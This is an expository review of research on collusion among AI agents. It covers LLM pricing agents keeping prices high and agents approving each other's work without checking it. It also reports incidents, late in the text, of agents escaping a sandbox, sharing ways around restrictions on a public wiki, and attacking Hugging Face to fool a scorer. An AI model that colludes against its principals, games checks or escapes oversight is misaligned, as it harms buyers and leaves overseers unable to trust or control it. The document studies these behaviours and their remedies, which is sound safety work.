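The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, published in 2024 in the *Journal of Political Economy*. German stations have to report their price changes to a central database, which gave the researchers a detailed record. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but nobody had published a list of which stations used it.

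The researchers inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large those price changes were, and how quickly it responded to its rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures changed at about the same time.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might buy software when local business is already changing. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its whole brand, which head office usually decides for reasons that have little to do with one town.

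Margins rose after adoption at stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it had merely been better at finding the most profitable price, stations without competitors should have gained as well. Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which would make sense if the algorithms took time to learn.

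The study cannot show how the software kept margins high. The researchers had no access to the programs, so they could not force a price cut as Calvano did. Competing stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier, so the cause might have been a shared program rather than separate programs that had learned to retaliate. Some stations that the researchers counted as adopters may just have had a new manager who changed prices more often. Still, the study used prices that drivers actually paid, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for margins to rise only where all the competitors had adopted the software.

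Other field evidence is less direct. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Higher markups alone do not show that competition weakened, because markups would also rise if AI helped each firm judge what its customers were willing to pay.

### Are the laboratory markets too simple?

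Sceptics object that the simulated markets leave out most of what makes collusion hard. In real markets, sellers have different costs and products, demand changes, new competitors arrive, and managers can overrule the software. Q-learners, which are programs that learn by trial and error, are also unrealistically slow and can need decades of hourly price changes to settle on a strategy. Until then they lose money on experiments, and a competitor can exploit their predictable habits.

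A company could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation before using it, but only if the simulation resembled the real market and the rival's program. A program that has learned to cooperate with one opponent may not cooperate with another.

The objection about speed applies much less to language models, because they need no special training. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, language model agents reached high prices within 300 rounds, which is less than two weeks at one price change an hour. Language models are also less predictable than Q-learners, though a rival that adapts quickly enough can still undercut them and take most of the profit.

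Researchers have only partly answered the objection that these simulations are too simple. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues added noise, uneven demand and different agents to their market. But Lee and Park found that adding a single seller can make a large difference, and Bichler and colleagues found the same for changing what the agents see. The size of the effect in a simulation is therefore a poor guide to its size in any particular real market.

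Companies no longer rely only on pricing algorithms that learn slowly. According to Fish and colleagues, the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. A study of such markets could, like the German study, compare places where one seller has adopted the software with places where all of them have.

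## What sustains collusion between sellers and what breaks it

Most pricing experiments give every seller the same program. In a real market, one shop might use Google's model, another a cheaper one, and a third might set prices by hand. These differences could make high prices easier or harder to sustain.

### Differences in patience and information

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such differences one at a time. Their agents competed in the standard laboratory market and ran mostly on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers. Each of ten versions of the market ran ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. A run stopped early once all the prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

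Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts ended up charging 1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0, meaning that only the current round counted, charged the competitive price. A market with one seller of each kind had an average price of 1.62, 10% above the competitive price.

In theory, this last market should have been fully competitive, because the impatient seller should undercut any collusive price. But in a typical run, the patient seller stayed at about 1.65 and the impatient one at about 1.60. This is partly because, even without collusion, a seller that keeps its own price high pulls up its rival's. In this market, the most profitable one-round reply to a price of 1.65 is about 1.55.

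Unequal information had a slightly larger effect. When only one of two patient sellers could see the other's past prices, the average price was 1.58, or 7% above the competitive level. The earlier example of two sellers choosing High or Low shows why this might happen. If a seller's rival notices an undercut only with probability ρ, the lowest discount factor at which the seller keeps choosing High rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.8 when ρ = 0.25. The seller with the poorly informed rival is therefore more tempted to undercut. This fits the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, where the uninformed seller stayed at 1.60 and the informed one settled at 1.55.

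A difference in model size hardly affected the sellers' prices. When one seller used a 32-billion-parameter model and the other a 14-billion-parameter model, they took 458 rounds to converge instead of 195, but their average price was still 1.78.

When a language model faced a trained Q-learner, their prices never converged, but if the Q-learner kept learning during the game, the lower of the two final prices was still 8% above the competitive level on average. Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that mixing types of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely is therefore too strong. Bichler and colleagues also found that language model agents could get simple undercutting programs to price above cost by setting a high price for them to follow.

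Collusion was less fragile in a smaller test with a second model, GPT-5-mini, with five runs of each version. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Differences between the sellers again lowered the average price, to 2.00 with unequal patience and 2.09 with unequal information, but both were still above the monopoly price.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient sellers. They reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers join the market, so these figures understate how far prices were above the competitive level. The table instead uses the competitive price for each number of sellers.

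| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Increase | Rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | Never |

By this measure, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did. Three sellers charged the full monopoly price of 2.00, perhaps because a round number is easy to settle on. The figure for five sellers is their lowest price in the final round, so the average buyer may have paid more. Adding sellers clearly slowed convergence, but its effect on prices was less consistent.

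### Who raises the price and who takes the profit

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on mixing models. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in the same kind of market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four providers, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of these models 20 times. The profit index in the table is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

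| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
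| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The index can be low even when sellers are not competing. The four GPT sellers earned little because their prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Four Gemini sellers also hurt buyers more than a monopolist would have, because in 4 of the 20 runs they stayed at their opening price of 3.00.

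Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combination of models mattered more. Mixing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek gave a higher index than the average of the two single-model markets, while mixing Claude with DeepSeek gave a lower one. This pattern is only suggestive, since none of the individual differences remained significant on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

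The way the models set prices may explain this. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices in the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. Gemini started and stopped at the highest prices, which raised the level at which its markets settled. GPT kept adjusting its price to its rivals', and two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices changing in most markets.

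DeepSeek gained more than Gemini from the high prices Gemini set. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. The gap persisted because Gemini rarely retaliated. After round 30, it answered a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time. When two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned more than any partner, Claude earned more than Gemini, and GPT earned the least. Lee reports the same order for the market with one of each model, but Claude was narrowly ahead of DeepSeek there, by 0.16 to 0.12.

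Given these scores, choosing which model to use is itself a game. Suppose two companies each supply the pricing agents for two of the four sellers. If both choose Gemini, their sellers score 0.72, and if both choose DeepSeek, 0.24. If they choose differently, the DeepSeek sellers score 0.87 and the Gemini sellers 0.59. The payoffs are ordered as in the game of chicken, since each company would like the other's agents to be the ones that keep prices high. The comparison is rough because the four runs stuck at 3.00 pull down Gemini's score.

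Keppo and colleagues, like Lee, found that the seller just below its rival's high price did best. The two studies seem to disagree because Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader in their market with two sizes of model, and it also earned more. But in the run they describe, the larger model led by keeping its price steady, while the smaller one charged more on average. The larger model ended at 1.75 and the smaller at 1.80, which gave the larger about 15% more profit per round. The studies differ more on speed. Four copies of DeepSeek-R1 took 542 rounds to settle, while most of Lee's markets without GPT settled within 30.

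### A person among the agents

A human seller could disrupt collusion by not taking part. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study this mathematically in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. They extend the two-seller market from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* to N sellers. The seller with the lowest price gets every customer, and prices range from 0 to 1.

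At first, every seller uses an AI agent, and the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. For example, they may all charge 1 and punish anyone who charges less. Then one owner switches off their agent and sets prices by hand. Collina and colleagues assume that the owner's external regret per round shrinks to zero, meaning that the owner eventually does about as well as the best single price would have done. The remaining agents keep their old strategies, including any punishments.

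The main theorem limits how high prices can stay. The argument is simplest if the person replaces the agent with the lowest profit:

1. All the sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so this seller was earning at most 1/N.
2. Its agent was playing a best response, so a person cannot earn more than 1/N either.
3. A fixed price p would earn p in every round in which all the rivals charge more than p. Since the person has no regret, this cannot average more than 1/N.
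4. The lowest rival price is therefore above p in at most a fraction 1/(Np) of rounds. Adding this up over all values of p shows that the lowest rival price averages at most (1 + ln N)/N. Buyers pay no more than that.

This limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. One person therefore gives buyers little protection in a market with two sellers but a great deal in a large one. For any other seller that earned no more than the median, the limit is less than twice as high. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the price stays near (1 + ln N)/N, so no better general guarantee is possible.

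The seller with the highest profit is an exception. The other agents may already be letting it undercut them. If so, a person can take over and charge almost the same price. Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators may therefore achieve more by making the less profitable sellers compete than by watching only the most profitable one.

The guarantee is stronger with several human sellers. If M people set prices by hand, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the agents do. This limit is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

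The results for a single person depend on the agents not adapting. Another theorem shows that if the agents know a person has joined and choose new strategies, they have an equilibrium with a price close to 1, however many sellers there are. Language model agents may be closer to this case because they can read the price history and change their plans, but the theorem does not show that they would find such an equilibrium.

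Laboratory experiments with people partly support the idea that human sellers help buyers. Collina and colleagues cite two studies in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms, and a third in which mixed markets could have lower prices than all-human markets because people and algorithms had trouble coordinating. The German petrol station data are also consistent with the idea, since margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted the software.

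### When owners choose their agents' strategies

In most experiments, the researchers choose how the agents learn. A company would choose whatever it expected to earn the most, knowing that its competitors would do the same. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, ask whether collusion survives this choice. They use a meta-game, in which each player's action is a whole strategy for playing another game. For Q-learners, it works as follows:

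1. Train 500 pairs of agents to set prices against each other.
2. Sort the agents by how much they earn with their training partner and against an opponent that knows their strategy and exploits it.
3. Combine each type of agent with a learning rate that controls how quickly it adapts to a new opponent.
4. Match agents that did not train together, and record the average profit of each combination against every other.
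5. Find the Nash equilibria of the resulting table.

The matches lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. When both sellers had a cost of 1, in one equilibrium they both used agents that had colluded with their training partners and adapted quickly. These agents earned about 70% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. In another equilibrium, the sellers randomised among three strategies and earned about 50%. Agents matched with their training partners earned more than 80%, so results from such matches overstate what agents that trained separately earn together.

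Collusion was weaker when the matches lasted only 3,000 rounds or the agents started with low expectations of what cooperation would earn. It also weakened when both sellers' costs dropped to 0.8, because undercutting became more profitable. When only one seller's cost was 0.8, collusion did not persist, and the lower-cost seller mostly chose an agent that competed and hardly adapted. Calvano and his co-authors found strong collusion even when one seller's costs were twice the other's, but their sellers did not choose their own algorithms.

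Luo and colleagues also built a meta-game for GPT-5 mini, with 50 rounds and only four possible prices. The strategies differed in the prompt's advice and in the record of earlier play the agent could read. Two strategies each formed an equilibrium close to full collusion when both sellers used it. One gave the agent a record of play against a Q-learner that colluded but was hard to exploit, with no advice. The other gave it a record of play against tit for tat and advised it to predict its opponent and respond as well as it could. Agents with neither a record nor advice mostly competed, unlike the agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

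An owner might produce collusion just by choosing which past games its agent reads about. However, Luo and colleagues analysed only six language model strategies, and a seventh might successfully undercut both of these.

### Bans, fines and new competitors

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this with enforcement in a market where two firms chose how much of two products to make. The study used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in every pairing, with 90 runs for each remedy. Firms in such a market can collude by each largely leaving one product to the other. Pairs of different models did this about as much as pairs of the same model.

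The enforcement system is a public "governance graph" that lists the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended), the evidence that moves it from one to another, and how a firm can return to good standing. An ordinary program, not a language model, monitors the quantities and applies the rules. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and a suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds. Penalties are meant to be large enough that their size times the chance of being penalized is at least the gain from colluding. If collusion adds 5 to a firm's profit each round and the program detects it 10% of the time, the penalty must be at least 50.

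*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested three remedies on two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, with seven runs of each. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a hidden charge that reduced the profit the agents saw and grew the longer and further they overcharged. The third was a new seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The table gives the results for the prompt that had led to the highest prices, along with the other studies' results.

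| Remedy | Study | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | *Mitigating Emergent Collusion* | Price index (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Hidden charge | *Mitigating Emergent Collusion* | Same | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| New seller with random prices | *Mitigating Emergent Collusion* | Same, with benchmarks adjusted for the new seller | 0.57 | −0.37 |
| Ban in the prompt | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% |
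| Warnings, fines and suspensions | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Same | 50% | 6% |
| Instruction to avoid collusion | Keppo and colleagues | Price relative to the competitive level | +57% | −29% |

Instructions not to collude had opposite effects in different markets. GPT-5 mini cut its prices almost to cost when Keppo and colleagues told it to avoid collusion, but in the market with two products, a written ban made the same model collude more. This may be because "do not collude" has an obvious meaning for a seller that only sets a price, while a firm that specialises in one product may not see specialising as collusion. An owner also has little reason to include an instruction that wipes out its profit, and a regulator would struggle to check whether the owner had included it.

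Financial penalties worked more consistently, but setting the hidden charge requires knowing the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator may not know. The charge has one advantage over a fixed fine, because in a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price that an established cartel eventually settles on, while fixed fines do not.

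The governance graph has a different weakness. The program looked for specialisation and concentration, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later measured collusion by the same two features. These could miss firms that shared both products equally but kept prices high by producing too little. Total profits fell by 16%, but fines may account for part of that. The program also intervened often, warning, fining or suspending a firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

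The new seller had the largest effect in the study of DeepSeek-V3.1, although it did not try to undercut anyone. It both took customers and disrupted the other sellers' coordination, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Can agents confess or be punished?

Competition authorities often waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. Suppose two firms face fines of 100 each, and the authority has a 20% chance of catching them if neither confesses. If one firm stays silent, the other expects to pay 20 by staying silent too and nothing by confessing. If one firm confesses, the other pays 100 by staying silent but only 50 on average by confessing at the same moment, since each is equally likely to be counted as first. Ignoring the profits the cartel would have brought, each firm does better to confess whatever the other does, even though both would expect to pay less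 if neither confessed.

Copies of one model may instead both stay silent. If each expects the other to make the same choice, it compares paying 50 if both confess with paying 20 if neither does. An agent also has no money of its own to lose. Leniency is therefore more likely to work on the owners, who could search their agents' messages for evidence of a cartel and report it. It does not help with tacit collusion, where there may be no agreement to confess.

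Sanctions carry over only if they follow the right party. The governance graph raises its penalties for repeat offenders, and the firms in the experiment kept the same identities throughout. An owner that could replace a fined agent with a renamed copy would start again with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues list such identity changes as an open problem, along with the difficulty of working out which agent is responsible. Attaching the record to the owner or its seller account would solve much of the first problem if owners cannot easily open new accounts. Responsibility is harder to assign because, in Lee's markets, the seller that raised the price was usually not the one that profited most.

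Agents' written reasoning can help investigators find suspicious behaviour, but it cannot prove or rule out collusion because the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

Changes to the market itself carry over best, because they do not depend on knowing who an agent is or what it intended. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest that online platforms can destabilise collusion by steering customers to cheaper sellers. Such rules also do not need agents to report one another, and relying on those reports is risky if agents tend to keep approving each other's conduct. Adding new sellers is less certain to work. The random seller in the experiment ignored the other sellers' prices, while a real newcomer might use a model like Gemini and pull those prices up.

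## Collusion against the people the agents work for

Agents that keep approving each other's conduct are also a problem outside markets. A company that runs many agents cannot have people read everything they produce, so it may have one agent check another's work. If the two approve each other's work without properly checking it, the company, which is the principal of both, bears the loss.

### Two agents that check each other

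Suppose agents A and B each write half of a program, and each reviews the other's half before release. Both halves contain a fault that is easy to find. If both agents approve, the company releases the program and pays each agent 10. If either reports a fault, the company holds the release, inspects everything, and pays 4 to each agent that reported a fault and nothing to an agent that approved. Apart from these payments, releasing the faulty program costs the company 30 and inspecting it costs 5.

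| | B reports | B approves |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A gets 4, B gets 4; company loses 5 | A gets 4, B gets 0; company loses 5 |
| A approves | A gets 0, B gets 4; company loses 5 | A gets 10, B gets 10; company loses 30 |

A gets 4 by reporting, whatever B does. If A approves, it gets 10 if B also approves and 0 if B reports. Honest checking and mutual approval are therefore both equilibria. The game is a stag hunt in which approving takes the place of hunting the stag, and A does better by approving if B is more than 40% likely to approve. Like the hunters, the agents benefit from trusting each other, but the company does better if they don't.

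### When agents can change their minds together

A Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, but agents that can talk may change theirs together. In 1959, Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as one where no group of players, of any size, can change strategies together so that every member gains while everyone else's strategies stay the same. Mutual approval is a strong equilibrium because 10 is the most that either agent can get. Honest checking isn't, since both agents would get 10 instead of 4 if they switched to approval together.

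Many games have no strong equilibrium. In the two sellers' game, Low–Low isn't one because both would gain by moving to High–High, and High–High isn't one because either would gain by undercutting the other. But a seller has good reason to distrust a joint move that the other would immediately abandon. In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston therefore defined coalition-proof equilibrium, which disregards any joint deviation that some of the players involved would gain by abandoning. Low–Low is coalition-proof, but honest checking isn't, because once both agents have switched to approval, neither wants to switch back.

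The company can change this by rewarding an agent more for exposing the other. Suppose an agent that reports alone gets 12 instead of 4. Reporting is now better whatever the other agent does, so honest checking is the only equilibrium, and it is also coalition-proof. The company has deliberately put its agents in a prisoner's dilemma, with T, R, P and S equal to 12, 10, 4 and 0.

Paying agents to report faults works less well if the agents meet repeatedly, because the threat of permanent retaliation can then sustain mutual approval at any discount factor of at least (12 − 10)/(12 − 4) = 0.25. The company also has to confirm each fault before paying, or an agent could earn 12 by reporting sound work.

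### Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable

Some AI safety researchers have long doubted that people could use powerful but untrusted AI systems to check one another, because the systems might all collude against the people using them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that designers can arrange such systems so that collusion fails even if no single system is trustworthy. He defended the idea again in 2022, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates it as a list of conditions.

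Collusion is harder when it needs many participants and a single refusal can ruin it. If each of ten checkers would join with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all ten would join only 35% of the time. With fifty checkers, the figure is 0.5%. But copies of one model that see the same evidence may all join or all refuse, in which case the chance that they all join stays close to 90% however many there are. Acting on every lone report also means acting on false alarms. If each of fifty checkers wrongly flags sound work 2% of the time, again independently, 64% of sound work will be flagged at least once.

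Drexler proposes addressing the problem of copies by using systems that differ in their histories, knowledge and objectives. This takes more than buying from several suppliers, because companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. Anderson adds that agents often share an environment, such as a company's code, and that something they all read there could make many of them misbehave at once. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different family of models than the agents, a practice that is still unusual.

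Drexler also wants some systems to compete at finding faults in others' proposals, which the payment of 12 for exposing a colleague is meant to encourage. Sceptics reply that agents far more capable than their designers would see that they all do better by cooperating. They might predict one another's reasoning well enough to cooperate conditionally, much as FairBot does with proofs. This argument fails if two agents' goals are exactly opposed, because they cannot both gain by cooperating. But designers would have to instil opposed goals reliably, and nobody yet knows how to do that with a large language model. The theory of repeated games does not settle the dispute, because it shows that collusion can be stable but not that capable agents will always find it.

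Collusion is also harder when agents have limited contact and limited memory. In Drexler's design, information flows only through a few chosen channels, and a fixed model treats each problem as a separate decision. An agent that remembers nothing cannot punish another agent for an earlier report, so the discount factor no longer matters. However, removing memory makes agents less useful for long projects. Limits on contact can also fail, because agents may hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and copies of the same agent may coordinate without messages.

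Finally, Drexler suggests withholding knowledge of the wider situation from the systems, so that they do not all know they could collude. But models trained on public text learn a lot about AI oversight anyway, and Anderson expects the incidents of 2026 to appear in future training data.

Drexler wrote mainly about question-answering systems whose inputs people control, but many companies now run agents with tools, long memories and shared workspaces. Collusion among such agents would show how far common practice is from the conditions on the list, but it would not refute Drexler's argument.

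### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Interactions among agents can also defeat oversight without any collusion. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents which are individually corrigible, meaning they let people correct them or switch them off, can be incorrigible as a group once they respond to each other strategically.

Suppose an agent finds an opportunity that will earn its principal 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise lose 10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while asking first is worth 6, because the principal will stop a bad plan. An aligned agent on its own therefore asks first.

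Suppose two such agents, with different principals, want the same opportunity. An agent that acts while the other is still asking gets it, and otherwise each has an even chance.

| | B asks first | B acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| A asks first | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A acts at once | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to ask their principals before acting, but it is also an equilibrium for both to act without asking, in which case neither principal can stop a bad plan. A developer that tested either agent alone would have found it willing to ask. The agents are not colluding, since they would both prefer the outcome in which they ask. But the example is a problem for any plan to build a safe group from agents that have each passed a test alone.

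### Approving work without reading it

The closest experimental match to the checking game is by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each one, both complete a task, exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But the messages hold about 1,000 characters in total and a log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so the agents can follow the rule only by rejecting. In 93.6% of runs across ten models, both agents accepted in the same episode at least once.

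The reward explains much of this. The agents earn 10 for each verdict that matches the quality of the work. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unread earns 10p on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In Luo and colleagues' tests p was about 0.87, so an agent earned 8.7 on average by accepting, which broke the rule, and 1.3 by rejecting, which followed it. Unlike in the checking game, accepting earns more whatever the other agent does. The agents do not need to trust each other or agree on anything, although some pairs did make explicit agreements.

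One could therefore object that the two agents separately broke an unworkable rule rather than colluded, and that the work they accepted was usually sound. But the company did not get the verified work it had asked for, and the agents would have accepted faulty work just as readily as long as nobody could send a log.

Agents develop the habit of accepting work without a raw log through the notes they write to themselves after each episode. One agent twice rejected work that proved correct, then wrote that "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Luo and colleagues examined 100 agents built on the open model Qwen3.6 and found that 98 had written a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without a log. Agents that had been rejecting such work accepted it the next time in 63.8% of cases after writing a note of this kind, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

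Penalizing agents for accepting bad work is a weak remedy, because the penalty has to grow as the agents improve. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong rejection loses 1. When 87% of the work is correct, the penalty for a wrong acceptance has to exceed about 12 points before rejecting scores better on average than accepting. When 99% is correct, it has to exceed 197.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 with a reward based on evidence. An agent always lost 1 point for accepting work without the log and lost nothing for rejecting it, whether or not the work was sound. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. When a log did arrive, they accepted work as often as before, so they had not simply learned to reject. This method needs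 a reliable way to confirm that the evidence has arrived. A simple text comparison could do that here, but many kinds of work leave no such log.

### Removing the reward or replacing an agent

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what stops collusion once it has begun, using a shorter version of the same game with only code-checking tasks. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents, 15 for each of three models, when both agents had accepted in the same episode for the second time. Cahyono then continued each history under different conditions, usually for five episodes. The table shows the share of those episodes in which both agents accepted.

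| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A fresh copy replaces one agent; rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Fresh copies replace both agents; rewards continue | 12% | 79% | 16% |
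| A fresh copy replaces one agent; rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fresh copies replace both agents; rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start collusion but not to sustain it. One Gemini agent noted that past experience favoured being pragmatic, added "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and accepted anyway.

The results support Drexler's condition of limited memory. When the rewards stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair. Deleting part of the record was less reliable. Deleting the earlier chat reduced collusion to 0% for GPT-6 Luna and 45% for Gemini, but it stayed at 100% for DeepSeek.

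Diversity helped less. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a different model and kept the rewards in place, collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents started fresh, the same mixtures of models colluded that quickly in only 38 of 90 runs. But the experiment does not test diversity as Drexler understands it, because the reward gave every model the same reason to collude, and none stood to gain by exposing its partner.

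The most effective remedy was to make the rule practical to follow. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages and planted faults in one agent's work, the other agent accepted faulty work in 2 of 135 cases. The figures for persistence may be somewhat high because Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes.

### A private channel within a team

In those experiments, both agents broke the same rule, but sometimes only part of a team colludes, at the expense of the common task. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, audited 19 models for this in simulated teams with tasks such as assigning software jobs or arranging hospital transfers. They gave two members a channel that the others could not see, without suggesting that the pair misuse it.

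Nakamura and colleagues measure the harm by comparing the team's score with its score in normal operation. They call the shortfall regret, meaning a loss to the common goal rather than to any one player. If a team that normally scores 100 scores 85 once two members have a private channel, the regret is 15. Since a shortfall can also come from honest mistakes, they also have a language model judge the conversations.

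Most models showed some tendency to collude when they had a private channel, but the evidence is uneven. In Nakamura and colleagues' example of an unprompted private message, one agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work. That reads like ordinary teamwork, though by dividing the work in private the pair may still leave the other agents with the worst tasks. They also found "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude and then often act normally. An auditor that reads only messages would therefore count some plots that were never carried out, while one that checks only results could miss failed attempts.

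### Eighteen thousand posts

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) reports about 18,000 posts on an almost disused German-language wiki by agents that described themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on timed tasks, usually with five questions each, that involved looking things up online. As far as Von Arx and colleagues can tell, OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet but not to write on it. The agents used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. They posted under 3,700 names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

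The cooperation developed gradually. The first posts, in late May, were lists of useful links. In mid-June the agents began to address one another directly, and activity on the wiki jumped. That activity almost stopped on 22 June, a day after visits from internet addresses that Von Arx and colleagues link to OpenAI. The researchers could see only what the agents posted, not their reasoning, and do not know whether the tasks were for training or testing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment. A few days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described similar activity on other websites.

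Von Arx and colleagues use "collude" to mean that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage their developers did not intend. The episode also fits the narrower meaning, cooperation that harms an outsider, because whoever runs a test learns little about an agent that copied its answers.

The posts are slightly puzzling in terms of game theory, because an agent with about a minute to answer a follow-up question gains by reading other agents' answers but not by posting its own. Sharing therefore resembles a public goods game, in which selfish players contribute nothing. Some of the posts may have been notes that agents wrote for their own later use. The agents may also have expected others to share answers in return, or may not have cared only about their own results.

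### The Hugging Face incident

Von Arx and colleagues believe that a separate group of agents carried out the better-known July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. They found a way to exchange messages, gained access to the internet, and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

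Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and that 700 joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI says that the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

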